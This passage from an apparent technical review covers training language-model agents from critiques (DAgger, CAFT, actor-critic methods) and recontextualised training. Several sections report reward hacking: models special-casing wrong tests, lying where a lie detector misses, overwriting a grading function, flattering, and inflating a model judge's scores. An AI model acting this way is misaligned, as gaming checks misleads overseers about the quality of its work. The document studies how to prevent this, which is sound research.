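The methods described so far revise an answer that is complete before anyone reacts to it. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns and receives a response from the outside world after each action. Suppose a customer asks an agent to exchange an item in an order, and the shop's system allows only one change per order. The agent makes the change immediately, and a critic points out that it should first have asked whether the customer wanted to exchange anything else. If a trainer replaces the action with that question in the record, the next line no longer fits, because it is the system's confirmation of the change and not the customer's answer.

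Write $h_t$ for the history before turn $t$, meaning the task and all earlier actions and replies. With $a_t$ for the agent's action and $o_{t+1}$ for the reply, a whole trajectory has the probability

$$\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Replacing an action $a_t$ with a correction $\tilde a_t$ changes the distribution of the environment's reply and, through it, of every later history. If the corrected action is simply spliced into the original trajectory, importance weights cannot fix the mismatch, because they only rebalance trajectories that could have happened. The trainer can either end the training example at the corrected action or execute it and let the task continue from there.

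### DAgger: the right action in the learner's own situations

This problem arose in robotics before it arose in language models. A simple way to learn from an expert is to record it at work and train a model to copy each action. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this can fail because the recordings cover only situations the expert got into. They don't show the learner what to do after its own mistakes. If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the expert's situations, its cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$.

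In a 50-step task, a learner with a 1% error rate in familiar situations would get about 11 actions wrong on average if its first mistake led to unfamiliar situations where it got everything else wrong. If it always recovered at once, it would average half a wrong action.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first copies the expert, then attempts the task itself, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The trainer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats the cycle. Because the learner's own actions determine what happens next, the data increasingly cover the situations it actually encounters.

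The extra cost is then roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When mistakes are easy to undo, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. When one mistake can ruin the whole task, as cancelling the wrong flight might, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

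In Super Mario Bros., a model trained to copy a near-perfect expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further back, so its recordings never showed how to get free, and adding more of them did not help. With DAgger, the model encountered those situations during training and learned to escape.

### Language agents and unfinished corrections

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to software repair. On each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or a stronger teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. The teacher labels every turn, whoever acts. A 4-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 27.3% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 22.9% after copying whole teacher trajectories and 23.4% after on-policy distillation, in which the teacher only scores the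 student's own tokens. An 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4% after copying and 26.2% after on-policy distillation. The leads over on-policy distillation were 17 or 18 tasks out of 466.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's predictions were from the teacher's on the student's own trajectories. With copying, the KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10, as the theory would suggest.

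A DAgger label suggests an action, but nobody finds out whether it would have worked unless the agent carries it out. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method in which the expert takes over from the student at a randomly chosen turn within the first 30 and finishes the task. The expert's actions are carried out, so unit tests can check the outcome. The trainer keeps only trajectories that pass and trains only on the expert's turns.

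This raised success on SWE-bench Verified by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with copying an expert that had acted from the start. Lauffer and colleagues also had to remove some trajectories that passed the tests but contained long stretches of rereading the same files, because training on them could make a model much worse.

### Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning

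A corrected action does not explain what was wrong with the original one. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding the explanation helps. Its method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), starts with trajectories by the student. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviews every turn. When it finds a mistake that affects the outcome, it writes one first-person sentence about what was wrong, such as "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", and then the exact action to take instead.

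The training example keeps the mistake in the history. A fixed message then says that a coach has flagged the last action and asks for an explanation and a better action. The student learns to write the expert's critique followed by the corrected action. On turns that the expert approved, it learns to repeat its own action, with a tenth of the weight. Every example ends at the correction, so no outdated reply follows it. The training is supervised, with no reward, and the finished agent works without a coach.

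Zeng and colleagues compared four training targets for the flagged turns, using the same student trajectories and expert annotations each time.

| Version | What the student sees | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Action distillation | History before the mistake | Corrected action |
| Correction only | History, mistake and flag | Corrected action |
| Critique only | History, mistake and flag | Critique |
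| Full CAFT | History, mistake and flag | Critique, then corrected action |

Only action distillation trains the corrected action under the prompt the agent will receive in ordinary use. The other three train a response to a flag that will never appear there, so they can improve ordinary actions only through the shared weights. Song and colleagues found little transfer of this kind from two-turn training on most of their tasks, which would suggest that action distillation should perform best.

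It did not. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed on τ²-bench, where the agent serves airline and retail customers, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Test and student | Untrained | Full CAFT | Critique only | Correction only | Action distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²: Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| τ²: Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
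| τ²: Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| τ²: Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 |
| WebShop: Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
| WebShop: Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| WebShop: Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
| WebShop: Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 |

Full CAFT beat action distillation in all eight rows, by 8.4 points on average, and training on critiques alone beat training on corrections alone by an average of 5.0. Without Nemotron on WebShop, which has an outsized effect on both averages, they fall to 5.6 and 3.1 points. Some of the remaining differences are small for tests with 60 tasks (τ²) and 100 tasks (WebShop), but all are in the same direction. Keeping the mistake in view made little difference by itself, since correction-only training beat action distillation by 1.3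 points on average.

The critique-only students may have learned more than explanations. The main text says that they never trained on the corrected action, but the appendix describes the critique as the expert's whole analysis, which ends with that action. Even without the action, a good critique reveals much of the correction. For example, explaining that the agent bought the item before choosing the colour implies that it should have chosen the colour first.

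The students could also have learned the expert's preferences. On τ²-bench, Gemma 4 31B simulates the customer and judges whether the agent has passed on the required information, but the grade also depends on a check of the final database. On WebShop, the agent succeeds by buying an item that meets every stated requirement. CAFT's average lead over action distillation was larger on WebShop (10.7 points) than on τ²-bench (6.0 points), so learning these preferences is unlikely to be the main reason for the lead.

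A further experiment suggests that the students adapted to which mistakes the expert detects. Zeng and colleagues let the coach correct flagged actions during the test. On WebShop, the number of corrections the three smaller students needed per task fell from 4.8–6.0 before CAFT to 2.7–3.7 after it. But their success rate with the coach's help also fell, from 80–81% to 68–75%. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the mistakes the coach doesn't flag had become more damaging. On τ²-bench, the trained students did better with the coach's help and needed less of it.

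### What the expert knows

The expert's advantage over the student comes partly from extra information. On τ²-bench, the expert's prompt includes the reference actions, the grading criteria and the customer's hidden instructions. When Zeng and colleagues withheld these, success after CAFT fell by an average of 7.5 points across the three smaller students. Replacing the critic's detailed instructions with minimal ones lowered success by only 2.7 points.

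Without the hidden information, CAFT still improved on the untrained students by 7.3 points on average, but for two of the three students it no longer beat action distillation with a fully informed expert. Much of the value of these critiques seems to come from knowing the right outcome.

Kim and colleagues found that such information can do harm, because a model that has seen the solution stops writing the checks it would otherwise need. CAFT may avoid some of this harm by requiring the expert to give reasons. On WebShop, the expert must justify each critique from what the student can see on the screen, and may not mention the target product. The expert uses the hidden information to decide which mistakes to flag, but the student learns reasons it could have worked out itself. The experiments do not test the effect of this rule separately, and τ²-bench and WebShop require less extended reasoning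 than Kim and colleagues' maths problems.

Gemma 4 31B was also tested as both the critic and the agent being trained. The two had the same weights, and only the critic's prompt contained the hidden information. Success rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on τ²-bench and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop. Corrected actions alone account for most of the WebShop gain, and the critiques add 1.4 points. On τ²-bench, corrected actions alone account for less than half of the gain.

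A second round of self-critique raised WebShop success slightly, to 62.1%, but success on τ²-bench fell to 65.4%, almost back to where it had started. Zeng and colleagues did not test self-critique without the hidden information, so their results don't show whether the model could have improved using only its own judgement.

### Copying the expert, and starting reinforcement learning

Training the three smaller students to copy the expert's whole trajectories made them worse at WebShop. They completed 15.0% to 19.1% of the tasks, compared with 24.3% to 43.1% without training and 53.1% for the expert. The trained agents often kept searching for products until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the students had learned how the expert explores but not when to stop.

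This fits the argument for DAgger, but such a collapse does not always happen. In the software experiments by Li and colleagues, copying doubled the smaller student's score. On τ²-bench, copying beat CAFT for the two small Gemma students, by 3.8 and 1.7 points, and an equal mixture of expert trajectories and CAFT examples did better than either alone.

Zeng and colleagues also tried CAFT as preparation for reinforcement learning. They ran 300 steps of GRPO on τ²-bench with Nemotron 3 Nano 4B from three starting points: the untrained model, the model trained to copy expert trajectories, and the CAFT model. On held-out tasks, the CAFT run scored about 5 points higher than the other two, and it matched the best result of the run from the untrained model in about 60 steps. Starting from the model that had copied trajectories gave a higher reward during training than starting from the untrained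 model, but no lasting advantage on held-out tasks. Zeng and colleagues suspect that copying had taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which GRPO then reinforced.

As in Constitutional AI, the reinforcement learning stage used fresh samples from the policy, so no critique or corrected action entered the policy gradient. The comparison covers only Nemotron, a choice that favours CAFT because Nemotron was the only small student for which CAFT had beaten copying on τ²-bench before reinforcement learning began. CAFT had already raised Nemotron's success by 12.5 points, so the later advantage over the untrained model may come mostly from that earlier gain.

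### Natural Language Actor-Critic

CAFT depends on an expert with access to the right outcome. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the critic along with the agent. A single model, given different prompts, chooses an action, criticises it and revises it. The critic predicts in a few sentences how the task will continue, judges whether the action was the best one and, if not, suggests an improvement. The exchange at the start of this section comes from one of the paper's examples, in which the critic predicts that a second change to the order will fail.

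To train the critic, the method gives the model the environment's actual reply. The model predicts how the task will continue from there and combines the reply and the prediction into a new evaluation. The critic then learns to write this evaluation without seeing the reply. Each update needs only one recorded step, which may come from an older version of the agent.

The agent learns from the revised action $\tilde a_t$ by supervised fine-tuning, with the loss

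$$-\log \pi_\theta(\tilde a_t \mid h_t).$$

The history $h_t$ contains neither the first attempt nor the critique, so the mismatch is the same as in imitation learning from language feedback. Hong and colleagues give several reasons for preferring this method to a policy gradient. In long tasks, a single reward at the end gives little information about which action mattered, and training can become unstable. A critique can also lead directly to an action that the agent would rarely have sampled. Finally, the update can reuse old trajectories instead of requiring fresh ones.

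The drawback is that the agent never carries out the revised action during training, so no reward shows whether it is an improvement. The loss trains the agent to imitate it at full strength either way. The convergence proof assumes that revision never makes an action worse, which Hong and colleagues concede is a strong assumption. Their critic is also far from perfect. When another model turned its critiques into predicted chances of success, the predictions explained 33% of the variation in outcomes on retail tasks, compared with 18% before training.

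The method still did well on tasks with several turns. The table gives success rates in per cent. The maths problems are the hardest in the MATH benchmark, and in Twenty Questions the agent must guess a hidden object. Training for the customer-service tests covered only retail. "Best of own actions" is a version in which the agent samples several actions from the ordinary prompt and imitates the one the critic selects.

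| Model and training | Hard maths | Twenty Questions | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 31 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: best of own actions | 56.4 | 24.2 | 29 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: revised actions | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
| QwQ-32B: PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| QwQ-32B: GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B: best of own actions | 71.2 | 31.4 | 51 | 36 |
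| QwQ-32B: revised actions | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

The comparison with the agent's own best actions is the most informative, because those actions are on-policy for the ordinary prompt. Training on revised actions did better in seven of the eight cases, by as much as 13 points on retail tasks with the smaller model. In these tests, the benefit of better actions from critiques outweighed the harm from the mismatch. A version that drew half of each batch from stored experience did about as well on the multi-turn tasks while collecting half as many new samples. Hong and colleagues also tried adding a policy-gradient loss that weighted each revised action by its estimated advantage, with a bonus for improving on the first attempt, as in SCoRe. The gains over supervised fine-tuning alone were marginal, and training took much more compute because this loss needs fresh samples.

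Reasoning models need an extra step because the reasoning before a revised action tends to mention the critique. A further prompt tells the model to rewrite that reasoning "as if the revised action were your first attempt". This removes the most obvious trace of the revision prompt, but the agent then trains on a justification written after the action was chosen, which may differ from the reasoning that led to the action.

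Training with one set of shared weights was also unstable. The model gradually became worse at following the prompts for criticism and revision, and in every run its score eventually collapsed to zero. Hong and colleagues stopped training before this became noticeable. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original prevented the collapse but did little to improve the final scores. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) keep the agent frozen and use reinforcement learning to train only a separate critic, rewarding it when the agent succeeds. However, the agent still needs the critic in ordinary use.

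## Training answers under a different instruction from the one that produced them

Rewriting a revision's reasoning, as Hong and colleagues did, removes visible references to the critique, but the critique may also have shaped the answer in less obvious ways. In two 2025 studies, researchers examined this without critiques by sampling answers under one instruction and then training the model to give them under another. Critique-guided revision involves the same change of prompt.

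### Clean answers from a prompt that encouraged cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, short programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was always wrong. A correct function fails that test, so the model can pass it only by cheating, which means adding a special case for that input.

The researchers first sampled answers with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. It told the model to make its code pass every test, adding special cases for incorrect tests if necessary, and the model cheated in 28% of its answers. To remove the cheating, they sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones that a judge model considered honest, and dropped any remaining cheats. They found two or three more by hand that the judge had missed. They then fine-tuned the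 model on the remaining 146 answers with the system prompt deleted, as if it had written them in reply to the problem alone.

After training, the model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though no training answer contained a cheat. When the only change was that the system prompt stayed in during training, a control model trained on the same answers cheated less than before.

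The researchers also trained models only on cheating answers. When they left the system prompt in, these models cheated only slightly more than models trained on clean answers without it. One reader of the post objected that this comparison is misleading, because a model trained with the prompt can learn to cheat when the prompt asks for it and not otherwise. The objection seems right. When the researchers removed the prompt from the cheating answers too, cheating increased the most.

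### What the clean answers still contained

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner think that the model picks up the trait from the reasoning before the code. In one training example, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, and a faulty test lists 20 as the correct output for 10, 20 and 0. The model notices the error, considers adding a condition to work around it, and then writes the correct one-line function. The filter keeps this answer because the code contains no workaround, but training on it still gives the model practice in thinking about how to satisfy a wrong test without being asked to.

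Half of the clean answers mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. The researchers drew ten answers at random and judged seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

Training on honest answers could increase cheating, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model cheats only after thinking about how to pass the tests. It thinks about this in 10% of its answers and cheats in 30% of those, so it cheats 3% of the time. Training on honest answers might halve that 30% to 15%. But if 32% of the training answers include such thinking, and the model learns to match that share, it would cheat 4.8% of the time. For a model that already thinks about passing the tests in 80% of its answers, the same data would reduce both how often it thinks about this and how often it then cheats.

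The researchers also trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's clean answers with the system prompt removed. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot from the start, cheated less. But every model cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

A rival explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it. This should work mainly when the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it share the same base. The effect also transferred to other models, so subliminal learning cannot be the full explanation, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

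The evidence that the reasoning causes the effect is still indirect. The obvious test is to train on the code alone, which Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner agree would be valuable. The filter may also have contributed. Another reader suggested that it favours problems where cheating is awkward, so answers to them can get little closer to cheating than talking about the tests. The researchers chose from ten answers per problem, which weakens this explanation because it keeps many problems on which the model often cheats. They confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect almost certainly did not cause cheating in the leading models of the time.

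### The opposite arrangement

A good instruction might influence training through the answers it produces, as a bad one can even when the answers are good. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) sampled answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, scored them with a flawed reward, and trained the model to give them under a more permissive prompt. For example, the model might write an answer after the instruction "be honest to the user" and then be trained to give the same answer after "lie to the user".

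Specification gaming means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The researchers argue that training on good answers teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt permits bad behaviour. Bad answers that earn a high reward at least appear in training as something the prompt allowed. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related method that also puts a request for the bad behaviour in the training prompt, but samples answers without a prompt discouraging it.

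The table shows four experiments from the 2025 version. In each, the reward favours the misbehaviour at least some of the time, and the test prompt contains no special instruction. Several figures are approximate.

| Misbehaviour | Model | Ordinary training | Recontextualised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting crude grading criteria at the expense of the task | GPT-4.1-mini | Gaming score rose | Gaming score fell by 0.34 on a 10-point scale |
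| Special-casing a wrong test | GPT-4.1-mini | Cheated in up to 33% of answers | Cheated in 11%, correct in over 53% |
| Lying where a lie detector may miss it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Lies rose by up to 48.6 points | Lies fell by 1.7 points |
| Flattery | Qwen3-8B-Base | Intended reward 15.5 | Intended reward 16.5 |

Only the lie-detector experiment used GRPO. In the first two experiments, the researchers sampled many answers, picked the ones that scored highest on the flawed reward and fine-tuned on those. The flattery experiment repeated a similar cycle three times, with a judge that rewarded both quality and flattery.

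The experiment with crude grading criteria best shows the direction of the change because it crossed three sampling prompts with three training prompts. When the two prompts were the same, gaming increased, whether the prompt encouraged it, discouraged it or didn't mention it. Gaming fell when the training prompt was more permissive than the sampling prompt. When the sampling prompt encouraged gaming and the training prompt did not, the score rose by 1.3 to 1.85 points, depending on the test prompt. The same arrangement had earlier produced a model that cheated after training on clean answers, although the training answers in this experiment were not clean.

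When answers were sampled without an instruction, only training prompts that encouraged gaming helped, and irrelevant ones did not. A general request to overfit to the grading criteria worked better than a description of the particular trick, so a developer may not need to predict exactly how the reward will fail.

In the programming experiment, recontextualisation helped even when the researchers took one answer per problem and did not select answers by reward. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training on what the model writes under a better instruction.

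### The GRPO experiment and its importance ratio

In the lie-detector experiment, Azarbal and colleagues used a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and catches 70% of lies. They gave an undetected lie a score of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and trained a reward model on comparisons between answers with these scores. A lie would score −0.1 on average, so lying scores better than telling the truth only if the model learns which kinds of lie the classifier misses.

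With ordinary training, lying increased by as much as 48.6 percentage points after about 300 steps of GRPO. A strong KL penalty could prevent this, but it also limited the training reward. All three recontextualised versions earned more of the intended reward, which gives no credit for lies, than any version of ordinary training. The best result came from sampling under the honesty instruction and training with no instruction.

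The same researchers later reinterpreted this result. Their update had compared an answer's probability under the training prompt with its probability under the sampling prompt, and the ratio often fell outside GRPO's clipping range. Many answers therefore contributed nothing to the update, which kept the model closer to its starting point. Ordinary training with artificially skewed ratios gave comparable results, and so did recontextualisation with random prompts.

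Clipping could also have blocked lies specifically. GRPO stops training on a well-rewarded token once its ratio is too high, and a lie is more probable after "lie to the user" than after "be honest to the user". So the lies that fooled the detector would have been among the first answers to drop out of training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because random prompts also worked. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that the direction of the change matters in reinforcement learning.

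The researchers now advise against correcting for the sampling prompt. Song and colleagues also dropped the importance weight, but they did so because their weighted runs were unstable. In the lie-detector experiment, the ratio made training look better. Azarbal and colleagues warn more generally that recontextualised answers are off-policy, which may hurt algorithms designed for on-policy data. They also warn that the accidental brake could prevent learning on harder tasks.

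The version presented at ICML 2026 replaces the lie detector with a task in which the model can overwrite the function that grades its code, and reports that recontextualisation prevents this overwriting as well. According to *Vili Kohonen's Shortform*, the paper's detailed results show that inoculation prompting left fairly high rates of cheating, while steering the model away from cheating during sampling worked best and often eliminated it. The samples were small.

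### The cost to instruction-following

Recontextualisation trains a model on answers that do not follow the prompt. In the GRPO experiment, only about a quarter of the answers were deceptive at first, but the versions that trained under the lying instruction included it in every prompt. This could teach a model to pay less attention to instructions.

On IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as word limits, the Llama model scored about 0.68 before training. Ordinary training left it near 0.65, while the worst recontextualised run fell to about 0.51. The extra drop disappeared with a better detector, which caught 95% of lies.

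The flattery experiment showed a smaller cost. AlpacaEval, the second column of scores, measures the general quality of answers.

| Sampling prompt → training prompt | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.1 | 23.3 |
| Neutral → neutral | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Don't flatter → neutral | 55.5 | 31.9 |
| Don't flatter → flatter | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| Neutral → flatter | 55.5 | 29.3 |

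All three recontextualised versions lost about 2 points on IFEval compared with ordinary training. General quality fell only when the training prompt asked for flattery. The safest choice in this table is to discourage the misbehaviour during sampling and train under an ordinary prompt.

Recontextualised training also has a drawback when the reward is already good. With the better detector, ordinary training reduced lying from 11.2% to 4.4% of answers, while recontextualised training reduced it only to 6.0% and earned less of the intended reward. A developer who cannot tell how flawed a reward is would be accepting worse results if the reward is good in exchange for protection if it is flawed.

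### When the model misbehaves despite the instruction

A discouraging prompt makes misbehaviour rarer, but the misbehaviour that remains could be worse. A model told to cheat is only following the instruction when it does so, but one that cheats after being told not to may have reasoned that it shouldn't cheat and will do it anyway. If the flawed reward is high, training reinforces that reasoning together with the cheat. The experiment with clean answers makes this worry more credible, because the reasoning in that experiment seems to have mattered more than the final code.

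Changing the prompt after sampling may not help much. Suppose a permissive prompt leads a model to cheat. Reinforcing the answer under the same prompt can strengthen just the link between that prompt and cheating, so that the cheating largely disappears in ordinary use. But if the model cheated for some other reason, the update is more likely to strengthen a general tendency to cheat.

*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that Anthropic found misbehaviour spread further in reinforcement learning when the context made it look worse, but the post's own supervised fine-tuning experiments did not reproduce this. Neither result directly tests recontextualisation, which replaces a discouraging prompt with a permissive one before training.

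The main reply is that sampling under a permissive prompt produces far more misbehaviour to reinforce. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that models with an inoculation prompt began giving risky advice earlier in reinforcement learning. Kohonen argues for steering models away from cheating for this reason, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which an inoculated model still cheated almost half the time when the test prompt told it not to. If a discouraging prompt removes nearly all the cheating, the few bad examples left may do little harm overall, even if each does more harm than usual. That would depend on how strongly the reward favours them, and the experiments don't measure how much harm each remaining cheat does.

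One compromise would be to sample under the discouraging prompt and discard any answer that is too improbable under the training prompt. Using the probability ratio to filter answers instead of weighting them would avoid very large weights, but it might also discard the answers the model would learn the most from.

A permissive training prompt may also only hide bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models could look fine on standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training prompt, even if the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* adds that training with even an arbitrary fixed prompt can stop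 a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent.

Recontextualisation does fairly well when the test prompt encourages the unwanted behaviour. With a prompt that encouraged gaming, the gaming score was 3.97 after ordinary training and 2.22 after recontextualised training. In the programming experiment, when the prompt told the model to pass the tests by any means, cheating exceeded 60% after ordinary training and stayed below 35% after recontextualised training. If the method had only hidden the behaviour behind the prompt, these prompts should have brought it back. However, these tests cover only the behaviour that the reward encouraged, and Dubiński and colleagues also found broader misbehaviour that the training data did not contain.

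### What this may mean for revisions

Revisions could inherit traits from a critique in the same way, though this is an inference and not a finding of either study. If the critique makes the model attend to something, such as the listed tests or the critic's approval, that attention may show in the revision's reasoning, and keeping only correct revisions would not remove it. The model might learn good habits from a critique that asks for a general solution and bad ones from a critique that presses it to make a failing test pass, even if both lead to the same code.

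The effect may be weaker with critiques. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner used the same instruction for every problem, whereas critiques vary from answer to answer, so their influence may partly average out. A critique also contains information about the error, which gives the model something better to learn than an attitude. But a critic that always tells the model to check its work against the tests, for example, would act much like a fixed instruction.

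A direct test could use the same programming problems, each with one wrong test case. The model would answer each problem, and a critic would diagnose the actual mistake. Researchers would make three versions of the critique. One contains only the diagnosis, another also urges the model to make the listed tests pass, and the third also urges it to write a function that is right for every input. The model would revise its answer under each version. Researchers would train only on honest, correct revisions, matched across versions by problem and length.

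For each set of revisions, one copy of the model would train with the revision prompt included and another with the question alone. Every copy would then attempt new problems without a critique. If traits carry over, the copies trained on the question alone should cheat most when their revisions came from test-focused critiques and least when the critiques asked for a general function. These differences should be much smaller among the copies trained with the revision prompt. Detecting a rise in cheating from 5% to 10% would take about 430 test problems per model and several training runs per condition.

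Two more versions of the experiment would help locate the cause. One would train on the code without its reasoning, to test whether the reasoning is necessary, which the original experiment left open. The other would repeat the runs with an importance weight, to test whether correcting for the critique removes the trait or only slows everything the model learns from the revision.

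## When revision improves the judge's score but not the work

A revision can also fail by raising the judge's score without improving the work. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) observed this in models with fixed weights in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The same model acted as both author and judge, with a different prompt for each role. One set of runs used GPT-3.5 and another used GPT-4. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author then rewrote it.

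Pan and colleagues then hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays on the same rubric. Three of them rated each essay, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. The human scores for depth, detail and style stalled after one round or dropped towards the end. GPT-4 also scored its own revisions too generously, but the human scores for its later essays went up again.

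A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the dialogue, gave scores close to those of the human raters, so using a model as the judge does not by itself explain the inflated scores. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge are susceptible to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But the second judge was the same model too, so the dialogue must have contributed something. Perhaps a judge that has just asked for more vivid detail gives the revised essay credit for following its request.

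Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds, giving four combinations. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and it was wider with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. This is strange because one role in the mixed settings saw more history than either role did in the one-round setting. With 23 essays per setting, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the gap had disappeared.

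The revisions were skewed even before any training. A trainer who kept the judge's favorite version of each GPT-3.5 essay would often have kept a late one, written after human readers thought the essay had stopped improving.

### How a skewed score enters the update

Suppose the judge's score is the true quality $Q$ plus an error $e$. If the baseline is the mean score of the first answers, as in Song and colleagues' method, the average advantage of the revisions is

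$$(\bar Q_1 - \bar Q_0) + (\bar e_1 - \bar e_0),$$

where the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for first answers and revisions. A judge that is equally generous to both does no harm here, because the errors cancel. The harm comes from an error that grows with revision, which is what Pan and colleagues measured.

Suppose first answers and revisions both deserve a 6, but the judge has read the critiques and gives the revisions an 8. If the baseline is the mean score of the first answers, every revision gets an advantage of about +2, and training pushes the model towards text that is no better than what it already writes. Using the mean score of the revisions as the baseline would cancel the two extra points. The first-answer baseline preserves the signal from a good critic, but it also preserves the judge's bias towards revisions.

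An importance weight would not help, because it leaves the score as it is.

### Training against a model judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained policies against small judges based on Qwen3-1.7B, some of which reasoned before giving a score. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the results separately. Every policy eventually earned very high rewards from its own judge. Rewards rose fastest with the judges that did not reason, and the larger model's scores for those policies fell to a very low level. Its scores for policies trained against reasoning judges peaked higher and fell less, but they still fell as training went on. Because the larger model is also a judge, the experiment shows only that the small judges' scores stopped agreeing with those of a stronger judge.

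Even on problems with definite answers, the score can rise without the work improving if a model does the marking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that policies trained with reinforcement learning easily exploit untuned model judges even on grade-school maths. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of a judge's known weaknesses a policy will exploit in training, so that developers can screen judges beforehand.

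These experiments show that a policy can find a judge's flaws during training, but they aren't about revisions and don't show whether critiques speed this up. Critiques plausibly do, because a critique states what its author wants, so the policy no longer has to find that out by trial and error. The risk should be greatest when the same model writes the critiques and assigns the rewards, as in GOLF.

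The most direct evidence on revisions is more encouraging. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained Qwen3-8B on creative writing and research reports. The model answers, a critic built from the same model comments, and the model revises. A judge that cannot see the critique then compares each revision with its first answer. The trainer takes 2,000 or 6,000 pairs in which the revision won and applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

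$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x_0)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x_0)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before the update, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the revision $y_1$ gains probability relative to the first answer $y_0$. Both probabilities are conditional on the question alone, and the loss does not correct for the missing critique.

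Model judges scored the trained model higher on every benchmark. To see whether people agreed, three students compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which model had written which. The table counts majority verdicts. ("Co-evolving" means that the critic kept training as the model changed.)

| Comparison | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, or the original | 42 | 5 | 3 |
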